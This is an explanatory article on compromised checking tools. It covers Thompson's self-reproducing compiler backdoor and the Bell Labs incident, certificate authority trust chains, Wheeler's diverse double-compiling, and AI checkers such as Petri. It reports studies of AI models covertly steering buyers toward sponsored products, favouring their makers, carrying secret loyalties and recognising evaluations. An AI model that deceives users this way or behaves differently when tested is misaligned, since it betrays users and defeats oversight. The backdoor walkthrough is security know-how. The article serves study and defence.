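# Compromised verification tools: compiler backdoors, certificate authority breaches and AI checkers

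## What it means for a checking tool to be compromised

A verification tool inspects something for people who cannot inspect it themselves and gives them a verdict. Computer users rely on such tools because they cannot tell from the screen whether a program does only what its makers describe, whether a website belongs to the bank whose name it shows, or whether an AI assistant recommends a product for the buyer's sake or the seller's. In the strict sense, a tool is compromised when someone has altered it or taken control of it so that its verdicts are false. A user who receives a false verdict usually cannot tell whether sabotage or an ordinary fault caused it.

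Trust is unavoidable. Nobody grows all their own food, as the computer scientist David A. Wheeler points out in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He thinks the problem begins when people cannot independently verify what they trust. Someone who doubts a kitchen scale can test it with a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Most users have no similar test for a compiler, which turns the text of a program into something a computer can run, or for a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites. They also have none for an AI checker, a newer kind of tool that tests whether an AI system behaves as it should.

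### Source code, binaries and compilers

People write programs as source code. The installation guide for the programming language Go includes a test program whose one working line is `fmt.Printf("hello, world\n")`. Someone who has never programmed can guess that it displays "hello, world" on the screen. Before a computer can run the program, a compiler has to translate it into a binary (also called an executable), a file of machine instructions that looks to a human reader like a long run of numbers.

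Suppose an attacker wants the program to also send the user's passwords to a stranger. Anyone who reads the source code would see the extra lines, so it is much safer for the attacker to change the binary, which hardly anyone reads. Many security reviews look only at source code and, as Wheeler (2009) notes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, assume that it accurately represents what the computer runs. The compiler is therefore an indirect checking tool, because conclusions drawn from reading source code are reliable only if the compiler translates it accurately. Wheeler defines a binary as corresponding to its source code if and only if it always behaves as the source code specifies, provided that the machine or system running it works correctly. He calls a binary that fails this condition "corrupted".

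Compiling the source code again and checking whether the same binary comes out can expose a binary that somebody altered after compilation. But if the compiler itself inserts the password-stealing code, it will do so again the second time, and the two binaries will match.

A careful reviewer might then read the compiler's source code. But the compiler is also a program, and another compiler, often an older version of the same one, must have produced the binary now in use. A compiler is called self-hosting when it is written in the language it translates, so building a new copy takes an old one. Go's compiler is self-hosting. Building Go 1.24 requires at least Go 1.22, which requires Go 1.20, which requires Go 1.17, which requires Go 1.4. Go 1.4 still had a compiler written in the older language C, so building it takes a C compiler, which is a binary that also had to be built. Rust's developers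 wrote that language's first compiler in OCaml, another language, and abandoned it long ago. The project's guide, *What Bootstrapping does*, gives only one way to build a modern version, using a slightly older one that the build script downloads.

Most users install a ready-made compiler binary. The self-reproducing backdoor that Ken Thompson described passes from each compiler binary to the next one it compiles, while the source code stays clean.

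### Certificates, followed through one connection

Suppose a customer in a café types the address of a small bookshop into a browser. Whoever runs the café's wireless network could send back a perfect copy of the shop's site. The browser uses digital signatures to tell the real site from the copy.

The shop's server has a private key and a public key. To sign a piece of data, the server computes the data's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and encrypts the hash with the private key. Anyone can decrypt the result with the public key, hash the data again and compare the two hashes. If they match, the data are very probably intact and the signer very probably holds the private key, according to the *CA/FAQ* from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

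An impostor can make a pair of keys too, so the browser still has to learn which public key is the shop's. This is the purpose of a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given website. The signature comes from a certificate authority, or CA. If the shop uses the nonprofit CA Let's Encrypt, the connection goes roughly as follows:

1. The server sends its certificate, which contains the shop's domain name and public key, along with the certificates of one or more CAs.
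2. The browser compares the domain name in the certificate with the address that the customer typed.
3. It checks the signature on the shop's certificate with the public key of an intermediate CA, which does the everyday signing. Let's Encrypt has one named YE1.
4. It checks who signed the intermediate's own certificate, and who signed that signer's, and so on upwards. The default chain from YE1 leads through Root YE and ISRG Root X2 to ISRG Root X1.
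5. It stops at a root CA that is in its root store, the list of CAs that the browser trusts. A root CA signs its own certificate, which proves nothing about who runs it. Being on the list is what counts.
6. The server signs some data that are new to this connection. A copy of the shop's certificate would not be enough for that. It takes the shop's private key.

Let's Encrypt keeps the private keys of its roots offline and issues certificates to websites only from its intermediates. Its Root YE, which dates from September 2025, is not yet in the root stores, but browsers accept certificates under it because an older root has signed it.

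The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs go on the list. Mozilla discusses each application on a public mailing list. Google chooses CAs for Chrome on the basis of public information and continuing reviews, under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026). A page loads normally if its chain ends at a CA on the list; otherwise, the user may see a warning or an error page. Firefox lets users withdraw trust from a CA, but Mozilla ships a ready-made list because most people don't know what a CA is. As a rule, any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, so the bookshop's customers depend on companies the shop has never dealt with. This is why the DigiNotar breach of 2011 mattered far beyond that company's own customers.

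### AI agents and AI checkers

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software around the model, known as a scaffold, lets it search the web, run programs, send messages or buy things on a user's behalf. When an agent books a hotel, the user can see the booking, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent chose that hotel because it suited the user or because the hotel pays the agent's supplier.

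*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI agent, unlike a human adviser with a fiduciary duty, has no duty to act in the user's best interests or disclose conflicts of interest, and could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly argues that in long interactions, users cannot reliably tell whether the responses serve them or the developer's wish to keep them engaged.

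*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the products as sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search placement and 61.2% when the model tried to persuade them. The vast majority noticed no steering. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. The experiment is evidence of what a supplier could do, but not of what suppliers are doing, because the model was following the researchers' instructions.

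In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies, as supplied by their makers, to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges scored how favourable each answer was. On the resulting scale, 0 means that a model treats its own maker like any other company, and 1 means that it is wholly favourable to its maker and wholly unfavourable to the rest. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. They do not know whether the cause is a deliberate choice, a by-product of training or a tendency that the models developed without anyone intending it. A bias of this size does not show in any one conversation. Finding it took thousands of answers and a statistical test, which ordinary users will not carry out by hand.

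One of the best-known AI checkers is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic launched in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to test. An "auditor" model then invents the setting, such as a fictional company with emails and software tools, and plays the user. It questions the agent being tested over many turns, makes up the results of the agent's actions, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. Afterwards, a "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours, and people can read the most worrying transcripts themselves. Other checkers instead watch an agent during its real work.

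In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. The company warned that reducing behaviour to numbers always loses something, and that its measures did not capture everything it wanted from a model. Petri now belongs to a nonprofit and has more than 170 built-in scenarios, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic's list of behaviours for the first trial includes flattery, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. It does not include favouring the supplier over the user, although a user might well assume that a good score covers this. Researchers have also tried AI checkers on models with secret loyalties, meaning that someone deliberately gave the model a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests and did not disclose it.

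### Four ways a verdict can be wrong

Suppose a tenant sends a bottle of her tap water to a laboratory to find out whether it is safe to drink. The laboratory reports that it is safe, but the tap water is actually dangerous. This could have happened in four different ways, and the report would look the same in each case.

A checking tool may be malicious. Suppose a tenant sends water samples to a laboratory owned by the landlord's cousin, which passes every sample from the building. Spot checks are poor at detecting this, because whoever subverts a tool can make it work properly whenever someone is likely to be looking. For example, if the tenant tests the laboratory by sending ditch water from a friend's address, it will correctly fail the sample. In computing, the tool's owner may also be a victim, as when an intruder takes over an honest company's compiler or signing key.

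A laboratory can also be honest but have a faulty meter, such as one that drifted last winter and now reads low. Testing it with ditch water does help in this case, because the meter reads low for everybody. Wheeler makes the same distinction between accident and intent for compilers. He calls any binary that doesn't match its source code corrupted, but calls it maliciously corrupted only if somebody caused the mismatch on purpose.

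Suppose instead that the staff and the meter are both reliable, but the landlord offers to fill the bottle and uses spring water from a supermarket. The tool is sound but the input is false, so a better meter would not help. The tenant has to fill the bottle herself. AI checkers face a form of this problem because the model being tested can sometimes recognise the test. Once it does, Anthropic concedes, researchers no longer see how it behaves in general. Petri's third version therefore has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and scaffold the model would have in real use. Finke and Casper had the same difficulty. In all four companies with a measurable bias, the newest models were the least biased, but the researchers could not tell whether those models were fairer or just better at noticing an evaluation.

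A check can also mislead when nobody cheated and nothing broke. Suppose the laboratory tested for bacteria, found none and wrote "safe", but the danger was lead from old pipes, which it never tests for. The test covered less than the tenant assumed. People often misunderstand certificates in the same way, since a CA vouches only that whoever runs a site controls its domain name. A swindler who registers a misspelt version of the bookshop's address can get a valid certificate for it. Wheeler gives a similar warning about his test of whether a compiler's binary matches its source code. A pass shows only that reading the source code is a sound way to find out whether the compiler is harmless.

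An AI judge made the same kind of mistake in a small simulation in Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). A shopping assistant asked a simulated buyer one question, and a separate model then recommended one of two products. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's, the buyer answered truthfully, and the sponsored product's share of the choices rose from 40% to 70% over 40 cases. Merely mentioning that the platform would profit changed nothing. The judge examined 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said, including five that were clearly worse for the buyer by Li's measure. The same judge gave all 20 conversations a failing score when separately rating whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products.

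## The self-reproducing compiler backdoor described by Ken Thompson

The idea of a compiler that passes a hidden backdoor on to its successors predates the Ken Thompson lecture that made it famous. From March 1972 to June 1973, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, looked for security holes in Multics, a large multi-user computer system. The Air Force had asked Honeywell, the supplier, to help make Multics more secure, and Honeywell had replied that it was already secure enough.

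A trap door, now usually called a backdoor, is hidden code that lets an intruder past a system's protections. If it exists only in the binary, nobody can find it by reading the source code, but recompiling the system removes it. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described a way for it to survive. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the language PL/I. An intruder could change the PL/I compiler so that it detected when it was compiling part of the core, added a trap door, and left the extra instructions out of the printed listing. Because the compiler was also written in PL/I, the change could maintain itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell thought this "quite practical". They estimated the cost at perhaps five times a figure given elsewhere in the report as less than $4,000, and added that even several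 hundred times as much would be nominal to a foreign agent.

Karger and Schell planted an ordinary trap door on the Multics development machine at MIT to see whether anyone would notice, though they did not build the compiler version. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recalled that Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Nobody found it until about a year after their earlier report came out, even though the report contained a hint. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system. Recompiling is a good remedy for an ordinary trap door, but not for one that the compiler puts back.

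Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, read about the idea and built it. He described the result when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the proper reference. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

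### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson began with an old programming puzzle: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The obvious approach fails. The program has to contain the text that it prints, but that text has to include the instruction to print it, and so on without end. The way out is to store one piece of text and use it twice. An English sentence can do the same:

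> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole line. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own source code a quine. Thompson needed quines because another program can easily write one, and because a quine can contain any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

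His next example was harmless and came from the compiler for C, the language of Unix. In text inside a C program, the two characters `\n` stand for a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10, but the compiler's source code need not contain that number. A simplified version of the relevant line is "if the character after the backslash is n, return `\n`". This works because the existing compiler binary already turns `\n` into 10 when it compiles the line.

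Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. Writing "return `\v`" produces an error, because the existing binary has no rule for `\v`. So the programmer states the number once, compiles, and then replaces it:

```
first version:   if the next character is v, return 11
later versions:  if the next character is v, return '\v'
```

The old binary compiles the first version of the source, producing a new binary that can compile the later version, as can every binary after that. All of them turn `\v` into 11, although the number no longer appears in the source. A compiler binary can therefore retain information after it is removed from the source and pass it on to later binaries. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

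In the last stage, Thompson put a backdoor where the number 11 had been. He changed the compiler to recognise the source code of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and compile it wrongly. The resulting program accepted either the user's real password or a fixed one that Thompson knew, so he could log in as anybody. On its own, this change would soon have been discovered, because anyone reading the compiler's source could see it. He therefore added a second insertion, aimed at the compiler itself. It was a self-reproducing program that carried both insertions. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) explains that this program has to restore both. If it copied only itself, the next compiler would produce a clean `login`.

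Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official C compiler, and deleted both insertions from the source.

### A toy version over three generations

Imagine a compiler whose whole source code is two lines long, and a login program of the same length:

```
compile(program):
    output translate(program)

login(user, password):
    if password is correct: let the user in
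```

The attacker writes a different version of the compiler, with four extra lines:

```
compile(program):
    if program contains "password is correct":
        put "or password is 'swordfish'" after it
    if program contains "output translate(program)":
        put these four lines before it
    output translate(program)
```

The compiler needs a copy of the four lines to carry out the instruction "put these four lines before it". Like a quine, the binary stores their text as data and uses it twice, once as the instructions to insert and once as the copy that the next generation will need.

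| Generation | Source code of the compiler | Binary that compiles it | What the new binary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six lines, with the backdoor in plain view | A clean one | Adds "swordfish" to `login` and the four lines to any new compiler |
| 2 | Two clean lines | Generation 1 | The same as generation 1 |
| 3 | Two clean lines | Generation 2 | The same as generation 1 |

Someone reading the source code could catch the attacker only at generation 1, which the attacker can carry out in private. The attacker restores the two clean lines before generation 2. When the generation 1 binary compiles them, it finds "output translate(program)", adds the four lines to its working copy, and translates the result, leaving the source file on the disk unchanged. The attacker may have left the company by generation 3, but whenever someone uses one of these binaries to compile the clean login program,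 the result still contains the line "if password is correct or password is 'swordfish': let the user in".

A reviewer at generation 2 or 3 reads two lines of source code, which match those of a clean compiler character for character. Because the source code is the same with or without the backdoor, neither a careful reader nor an automatic tool that takes only the source code as input can tell whether the backdoor is present. That depends on the binary used to compile the source code, and the source code doesn't show which binary that was.

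Some notation helps to show why rebuilding fails too. Write c(s, b) for the binary that comes out when compiler binary b compiles source code s. If s is the clean source of the toy compiler, then

c(s, clean) = clean  
c(s, bugged) = bugged

Both results are stable. Someone who starts with the bugged binary will still have it after any number of rebuilds from perfect source code. Moving to a different type of computer does not help either, because the toy compiler adds its lines before translation, so they are compiled for whatever machine the user has chosen. Removing the bug requires starting from another binary, which is also the principle behind Wheeler's test.

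### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson did not mention in his lecture that the backdoored compiler had victims. He worked in the research group at Bell Labs, and in the mid-1970s the backdoor reached the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, which ran its own Unix machines at another site. The people involved have left several short accounts, which disagree on some points.

Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C and Thompson's closest collaborator, gave the earliest account in *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982), posted to a public newsgroup two years before the lecture. He placed the backdoor in the C preprocessor, which prepares the source text before the compiler proper translates it. The effect is the same, since every C program passes through both. Ritchie wrote that "we" installed it on another system at the Labs. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a mailing-list thread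 on Unix history, recalled instead that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it.

John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, explained why PWB took a ready-made binary when it could have had the source. In *Joy of Reproduction*, posted the same day as Ritchie's message, Mashey (1982) wrote that C was changing so fast that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler's source. Like the programmer with `\v`, PWB always had to fetch the new binary along with the new source. Mashey's group had also been "sniping" at Thompson and Ritchie about security problems shortly beforehand, according to a fuller copy of the message that Plotnick (1983) posted the following year in *Need trojan horse info*.

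The backdoor had a flaw. In the same thread as McIlroy, Thompson (2021) recalled that PWB recompiled the compiler twice, and it grew by one byte each time. "The extra byte was my bug", he wrote. Such growth could raise suspicion when the source code hasn't changed. With perfect copying, c(s, bugged) would have been exactly the same file each time.

Besides the extra byte, the PWB group found an unexpected routine name in the binary. A binary can contain a list of its routines' names, and Thompson had written the hidden code as a separate, named routine. Linderman (2021), also in that thread, remembered that a colleague named Larry Wehr printed the list, possibly because of the growing file, and saw a routine that was not in the source. Mashey's 1982 message also gives the stray name as the clue, and adds that PWB would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had not been "lazy" in this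 way.

According to Thompson, the backdoor ended when the PWB group "played with it until they broke the quine part", though he was not sure they ever realised what was going on. Ritchie said it lasted several months, until someone copied a preprocessor binary from another system. These accounts could both be true, as Mashey mentions more than one affected machine. Mashey is the better witness on whether the PWB group understood what it had found, because he was there and wrote less than ten years after the event. He doubted that anyone would have known what happened if Thompson had not left everything lying around on the research machine, which implies that they did work it out.

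Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix ever contained the backdoor. He added that the National Security Agency was first acquiring Unix around that time, and that there had been "considerable temptation".

In a more dramatic version of the story, Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, the tool that translates a binary's instructions into a form people can read, so that even examining the binary showed nothing wrong. Wheeler's paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005, presents this as fact and states that nobody ever detected the attack. Schneier (2006) repeats it in a widely read security blog post, *Countering "Trusting Trust"*.

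The evidence that Thompson also altered a disassembler is weak. Neither his lecture nor his 2021 message mentions one, and neither do Ritchie or Mashey. The idea appears in *Viral Unix Compiler* (Shoppa, 2000), but only as a guess that "perhaps" Thompson had also doctored `od`, a program that displays the raw contents of a file. Shoppa thought that patching all the inspection tools sounded far more complicated than the original trick. Mashey, Linderman and McIlroy contradict the claim that nobody detected the attack. Thompson may have altered other tools, but the one that listed the routine names was working properly.

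Ritchie does describe one instance of concealment. The preprocessor left out its insertions when the user chose the `-P` option, which saved the preprocessed text to a file, so anyone using it to check the preprocessor's work would have seen nothing odd. A doctored disassembler is therefore technically quite possible. An attacker would add a third pattern to the compiler, one that matches the disassembler's source code.

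### Recognising programs that change

The backdoor can fail in practice because it finds its targets by matching patterns in source code, which programmers keep rewriting. In the toy version, a maintainer who renames `translate` to `generate` removes the backdoor by accident. The bugged binary searches for "output translate(program)", doesn't find it, and compiles the new source without inserting anything. The resulting compiler is clean, and so are all its descendants. A change to `login` does less damage to the attack. If someone rewords "password is correct", the next login program is clean, but the compiler still contains both insertions and would attack the old wording if it ever came back.

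A pattern can also be too loose. The compiler might then insert password code into an unrelated program, which could crash and lead someone to investigate. No pattern is perfect, because no program can decide in general whether two pieces of code do the same job. A matching failure may be how PWB broke "the quine part" by playing with the compiler, although Thompson did not explain what they had done.

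An attacker can prepare for much of this. Several narrow patterns aimed at different parts of the compiler are harder to break by accident than a single one, and any pattern that still matches can restore the rest. The attacker can also target parts of a program that hardly change for years, such as the names of standard routines that other programs rely on. If a pattern misfires, programmers may well take the crash for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. However, adding patterns leaves more hidden code for people like Larry Wehr to find.

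The objection is therefore strong against a backdoor meant to last for decades without maintenance, but much weaker against one that only has to last for months. A person who can log in as any user can install a fresh copy of the backdoor before a planned rewrite removes the old one, and the PWB backdoor seems to have survived for several months without such help. Karger and Schell had already conceded that a compiler trap door was significantly more complex than their other examples and required detailed knowledge of the compiler, but they still called it practical.

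### Thompson's moral and Wheeler's reply

Thompson thought the moral was obvious: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that this applied especially to code from companies that employ people like him. He used the C compiler as his example, but could have used any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler (which translates low-level code), a loader (which prepares binaries to run), or even a processor's microcode. The lower the level, the harder such a bug would be to detect.

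The word "totally" makes Thompson's moral very demanding. A programmer who writes her own login program and compiles it with Thompson's compiler gets a login program that accepts Thompson's password. To follow the moral, she would also have to write the compiler and the tools that first turn it into a binary, and then build the processor, which nobody does. Taken literally, the moral rules out trusting practically all software, and it doesn't help someone choose between a compiler that many people have examined and one that nobody has.

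In the milder summary printed above the lecture, Thompson asks how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, and answers that perhaps it is "more important to trust the people who wrote the software". This advice is hard to apply to his own attack. The programmers who wrote `login` had done nothing wrong, and from the second generation on, the compiler's maintainers may also be honest and still distribute a backdoor that none of them has ever seen. A user would have to trust everyone who ever had the chance to alter any binary in the compiler's line of descent, and usually does not know who they were.

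Karger and Schell report that, because of the compiler trap door, the highest class of the US government's 1980s security standard, known as the Orange Book, required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. This works only if the compiler was clean when the control began.

Wheeler regards trust in other people as unavoidable and rejects the moral as Thompson stated it. He points out that the lecture's title refers to trusting trust, not to trust itself. He argues that the attack showed that programs that process other programs can break the link between the source code people review and the binary they run, and that nobody had a practical way to check that link independently. If such a check exists, users can keep relying on compilers they did not write, much as they rely on a bank whose accounts are examined by an outside auditor.

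Wheeler has the stronger argument, at least for software. Thompson is right that no amount of checking source code will protect anyone from an untrusted compiler, and the toy version shows why. But his broader moral does not follow, because people can check more than source code. PWB found the backdoor by looking at the size of a binary and the names inside it. PWB was lucky that the attacker left these clues, and a dependable check has to work against a more careful attacker who leaves neither.

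Wheeler accepts that sound software running on a subverted processor is still subverted, and that testing whether two chips are equal is fundamentally harder than comparing two files. Thompson said in 1984 that a well-installed microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

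## Diverse double-compiling: testing one compiler with another

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences suggesting that a compiler like Thompson's could be caught by checking it with a second, unrelated compiler. An exercise on finding compiler bugs, published in 1970, had inspired him. He never pursued the idea and, Wheeler reports, eventually forgot it. Other people repeated it on mailing lists without trying it. In 2004 a contributor to the list for GCC, a C compiler that most Linux systems include, knew of no ongoing effort to run such a check, and another guessed that they all more or less hoped someone else was doing it.

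Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling and gave the first public demonstration in his 2005 paper. Schneier found the paper interesting because "everyone knows that there's no defense" against the attack. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation added a formal proof and trials on GCC and on a compiler with a working backdoor. Spencer's idea and the 2005 paper covered only compilers that had compiled their own source code. The dissertation extended the method to compilers that had not, which include many in use.

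### The procedure

Suppose a user has a compiler binary, A, and the source code that supposedly belongs to it, sA. The compiler that turned sA into A is the parent, P, and its source code is sP. The user also needs a second compiler, T, that can compile sP. As before, c(s, b) stands for the binary that comes out when compiler binary b compiles source code s. The test consists of two compilations and a comparison:

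stage 1 = c(sP, T)  
stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1)  
A passes if stage 2 and A are identical, bit for bit

The user never runs A or the old binary of P during the test, so a backdoor in either cannot execute.

Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with P to check that it produces A. This cannot expose a self-reproducing backdoor, but if the result differs from A, the user is missing some detail of the original build, and diverse double-compiling would fail too.

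Diverse double-compiling works even though different compilers produce different binaries from the same source, a fact people often raise as an objection. Two C compilers will turn a one-line program that prints the result of 2+2 into two different binaries, perhaps even for different types of processor, but both binaries will print 4. Stage 1 and P are likewise translations of the same source code by different compilers, so the two files may have little in common, but they must do the same job. Because both are compilers, their output is itself a binary, and they must produce the same one from sA, just as the two small programs must both print 4.

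In 1984 a programmer named Draper proposed filtering a suspect compiler through a different one to remove any backdoor, and others later described most of the procedure. According to Wheeler, none of these earlier writers noticed that the final result could be identical to the original binary. This matters because any computer can check whether two files are identical, which is far easier than showing that two different binaries behave alike.

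### A toy case

Suppose a processor treats capitals and small letters the same. The compiler under test writes its binaries in small letters, and its entire source code is the instruction "Compile to small letters". This compiler is its own parent, so sP and sA are the same. T writes its binaries in capitals.

An honest binary of this compiler is `compile to small letters`. When T compiles the source code, it produces stage 1, `COMPILE TO SMALL LETTERS`. Stage 1 differs from the honest binary in every letter, but it is still an instruction to write small letters. When the user compiles the source code with stage 1, the result is stage 2, `compile to small letters`. The honest binary passes because it matches stage 2.

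Now suppose an attacker has replaced the binary with `compile to small letters and add swordfish`. The last three words stand for the whole backdoor, including the part that copies itself, so this binary reproduces itself from the clean source code. T does not add swordfish, so stage 1 and stage 2 come out exactly as before. The test exposes the backdoor because stage 2 lacks the last three words and so does not match the attacker's binary.

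T may have a backdoor as well. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Binary under test | Second compiler T | Stage 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Clean | `compile to small letters` | Match, correctly |
| Adds swordfish | Clean | `compile to small letters` | Mismatch, backdoor caught |
| Adds swordfish | Adds marlin | `compile to small letters and add marlin` | Mismatch, backdoor caught |
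| Honest | Adds swordfish | `compile to small letters and add swordfish` | Mismatch, though the fault lies in T |
| Adds swordfish | Adds swordfish | `compile to small letters and add swordfish` | Match, backdoor missed |

Only the last case deceives the user, and it requires an attacker to plant backdoors with exactly the same effect in both compilers.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main proof shows that if stage 2 is identical to A, then A does exactly what sA specifies. Besides definitions, it needs two assumptions:

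- T translates sP accurately.
- sP, accurately translated, is a compiler that translates sA accurately.

Stage 1 therefore translates sA accurately, so stage 2 does what sA specifies. If A is identical to stage 2, A also does what sA specifies.

The first assumption rules out a T for the wrong language, since a Java compiler cannot compile C. It also rules out a T that lacks a non-standard feature sP depends on, or that has a bug or backdoor affecting how it translates sP.

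A second proof shows that an honest compiler will pass the test, which makes the test useful in practice. This proof does require the parent to be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Output can vary because some compilers choose at random between equally good instructions, and some file formats include the time of compilation. Users can often get round this, for instance by fixing the random seed, which GCC allows. T doesn't have to be deterministic, so stage 1 could be different every time, provided it always behaves the same.

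Because the main proof does not assume determinism, an unpredictable parent can cause a false alarm but cannot make a match misleading. A mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match, because it shows that one of the second proof's assumptions is false but not which one. An honest binary would fail the comparison if someone added a few unused bytes to the end of it.

According to the slides for Wheeler's dissertation defence, the first proof has 19 steps and the second has 30, and a separate 10-step proof supports one of the second proof's assumptions. The program Prover9 found the proofs, and another program, Ivy, checked them. Any serious doubt is therefore about whether the assumptions hold in a particular case.

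The test assumes that the user compares the right files, which is easy to overlook. A subverted operating system could show a clean copy of A for inspection and run a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another computer. Users can also widen the test by treating parts of the operating system as part of the compiler, if they have the source code.

### Why T can be malicious in other ways

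T has to compile only one program, sP, correctly. The test would still be sound if T put a backdoor into every other login program it compiled, or crashed on half of all C programs. T may also be slow, expensive or made for a different processor. Wheeler calls T "trusted", meaning only that there is justified confidence that nothing in it affects the test.

Even with a T this good, using it to check A is safer than replacing A with it, because an attacker has to subvert both compilers. Replacing A would recreate the original problem with T in A's place, and T would probably have shortcomings in daily use.

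That is hard to arrange, because the defender chooses T and can choose it after the attack. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret. To be sure of avoiding detection, an attacker would have to put matching backdoors into every compiler that anyone might use. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the attacker needs only one weak spot and the defender has to protect them all.

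Wheeler advises choosing a T that shares no code or ancestor with A and preferably runs on a different operating system and processor. A T that predates A is particularly good because it is unlikely to contain a pattern that recognises A's source code. The copy must really be old, though, because an attacker could tamper with an archived one. The defender can also rename variables and reorder statements in sP before compiling it, so that a hidden pattern no longer matches.

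Diverse double-compiling is less vulnerable than other schemes that compare several programs to the mistakes that independent programmers sometimes share. Two teams might misread the same rule of the C language, but they will not both write a self-reproducing password backdoor by accident. The main danger is that one attacker has compromised both compilers or that the compilers share an ancestor, and no formal proof can exclude either. Wheeler compares a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, and each further test with a different compiler as T strengthens it.

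### Trials on four compilers

Wheeler's first trial, in 2005, was on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as T. The first attempt produced a mismatch, which Wheeler traced to two harmless faults in tcc. One was a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers, which made tcc compiled by itself write some instructions in six bytes when tcc compiled by GCC wrote them in three. The other was that tcc stored some ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and never set the last two, so whatever was already in memory ended up in the binary. Once he had worked around both faults, the files matched.

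A test that detects two stray bytes would be very unlikely to miss a backdoor, which needs many more. But the trial provides little evidence of whether tcc was clean, because Wheeler had also used GCC to build the first tcc in the chain. A backdoor that GCC had planted in tcc could have appeared on both sides of the comparison. The trial was the first public demonstration that the method works on a real compiler.

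One of Wheeler's examiners asked him to try it on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written for research, one honest and one with a trusting-trust backdoor. The two gave identical results for a program that calculates factorials, and both could reproduce themselves from the honest source code. They differed on a dummy login program, which printed "This is the correct login" when compiled with the honest compiler and "incorrect" when compiled with the other. With an ordinary Lisp system as T, stage 2 matched the honest compiler's binary and not the corrupted one.

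The corrupted binary was about 270 lines longer, and the extra lines included the text of the login program. Wheeler remarks that no compiler should be looking for that text. This was an easy case, since Goerigk had not tried to disguise the backdoor, and the backdoor worked only if the compiler's source code exactly matched the text it had stored. Disguise would have made the cause of the mismatch harder to find, but it would not have helped the binary pass, because any difference between the files is a mismatch.

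For the last trial, Wheeler chose GCC because he wanted a large compiler that industry relied on. He used icc, a compiler from the chip maker Intel, as T. The two compilers were unlikely to share an ancestor, because Intel doesn't publish icc under GCC's licence, so copying much of GCC's code into it would have been a serious copyright violation. Wheeler used an old version of GCC, 3.0.4, because icc could not easily compile the newer ones he tried.

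He and a colleague had first hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. After many attempts they gave up, because Fedora had not recorded everything needed to build the same file again. Wheeler built a fresh GCC binary instead and tested that. Three things got in the way:

- The binary contained the name of the folder in which he had built it, so he had to use the same name in the test.
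- The build instructions used an outdated form of a common Unix command, which modern systems misread.
- GCC's build process failed to recompile one of its own libraries, although the manual described a full rebuild. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of the work of two compilers.

The last of these took an extremely long time to trace. After Wheeler corrected the build, all seven files that make up the C compiler came out identical, including the main one of more than six million bytes. He left out the assembler and linker, separate programs that GCC needs to finish a binary. The trial shows that the method can work on a large compiler, but it did not show that the GCC binaries people were using were free of backdoors.

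### The check on GNU Mes

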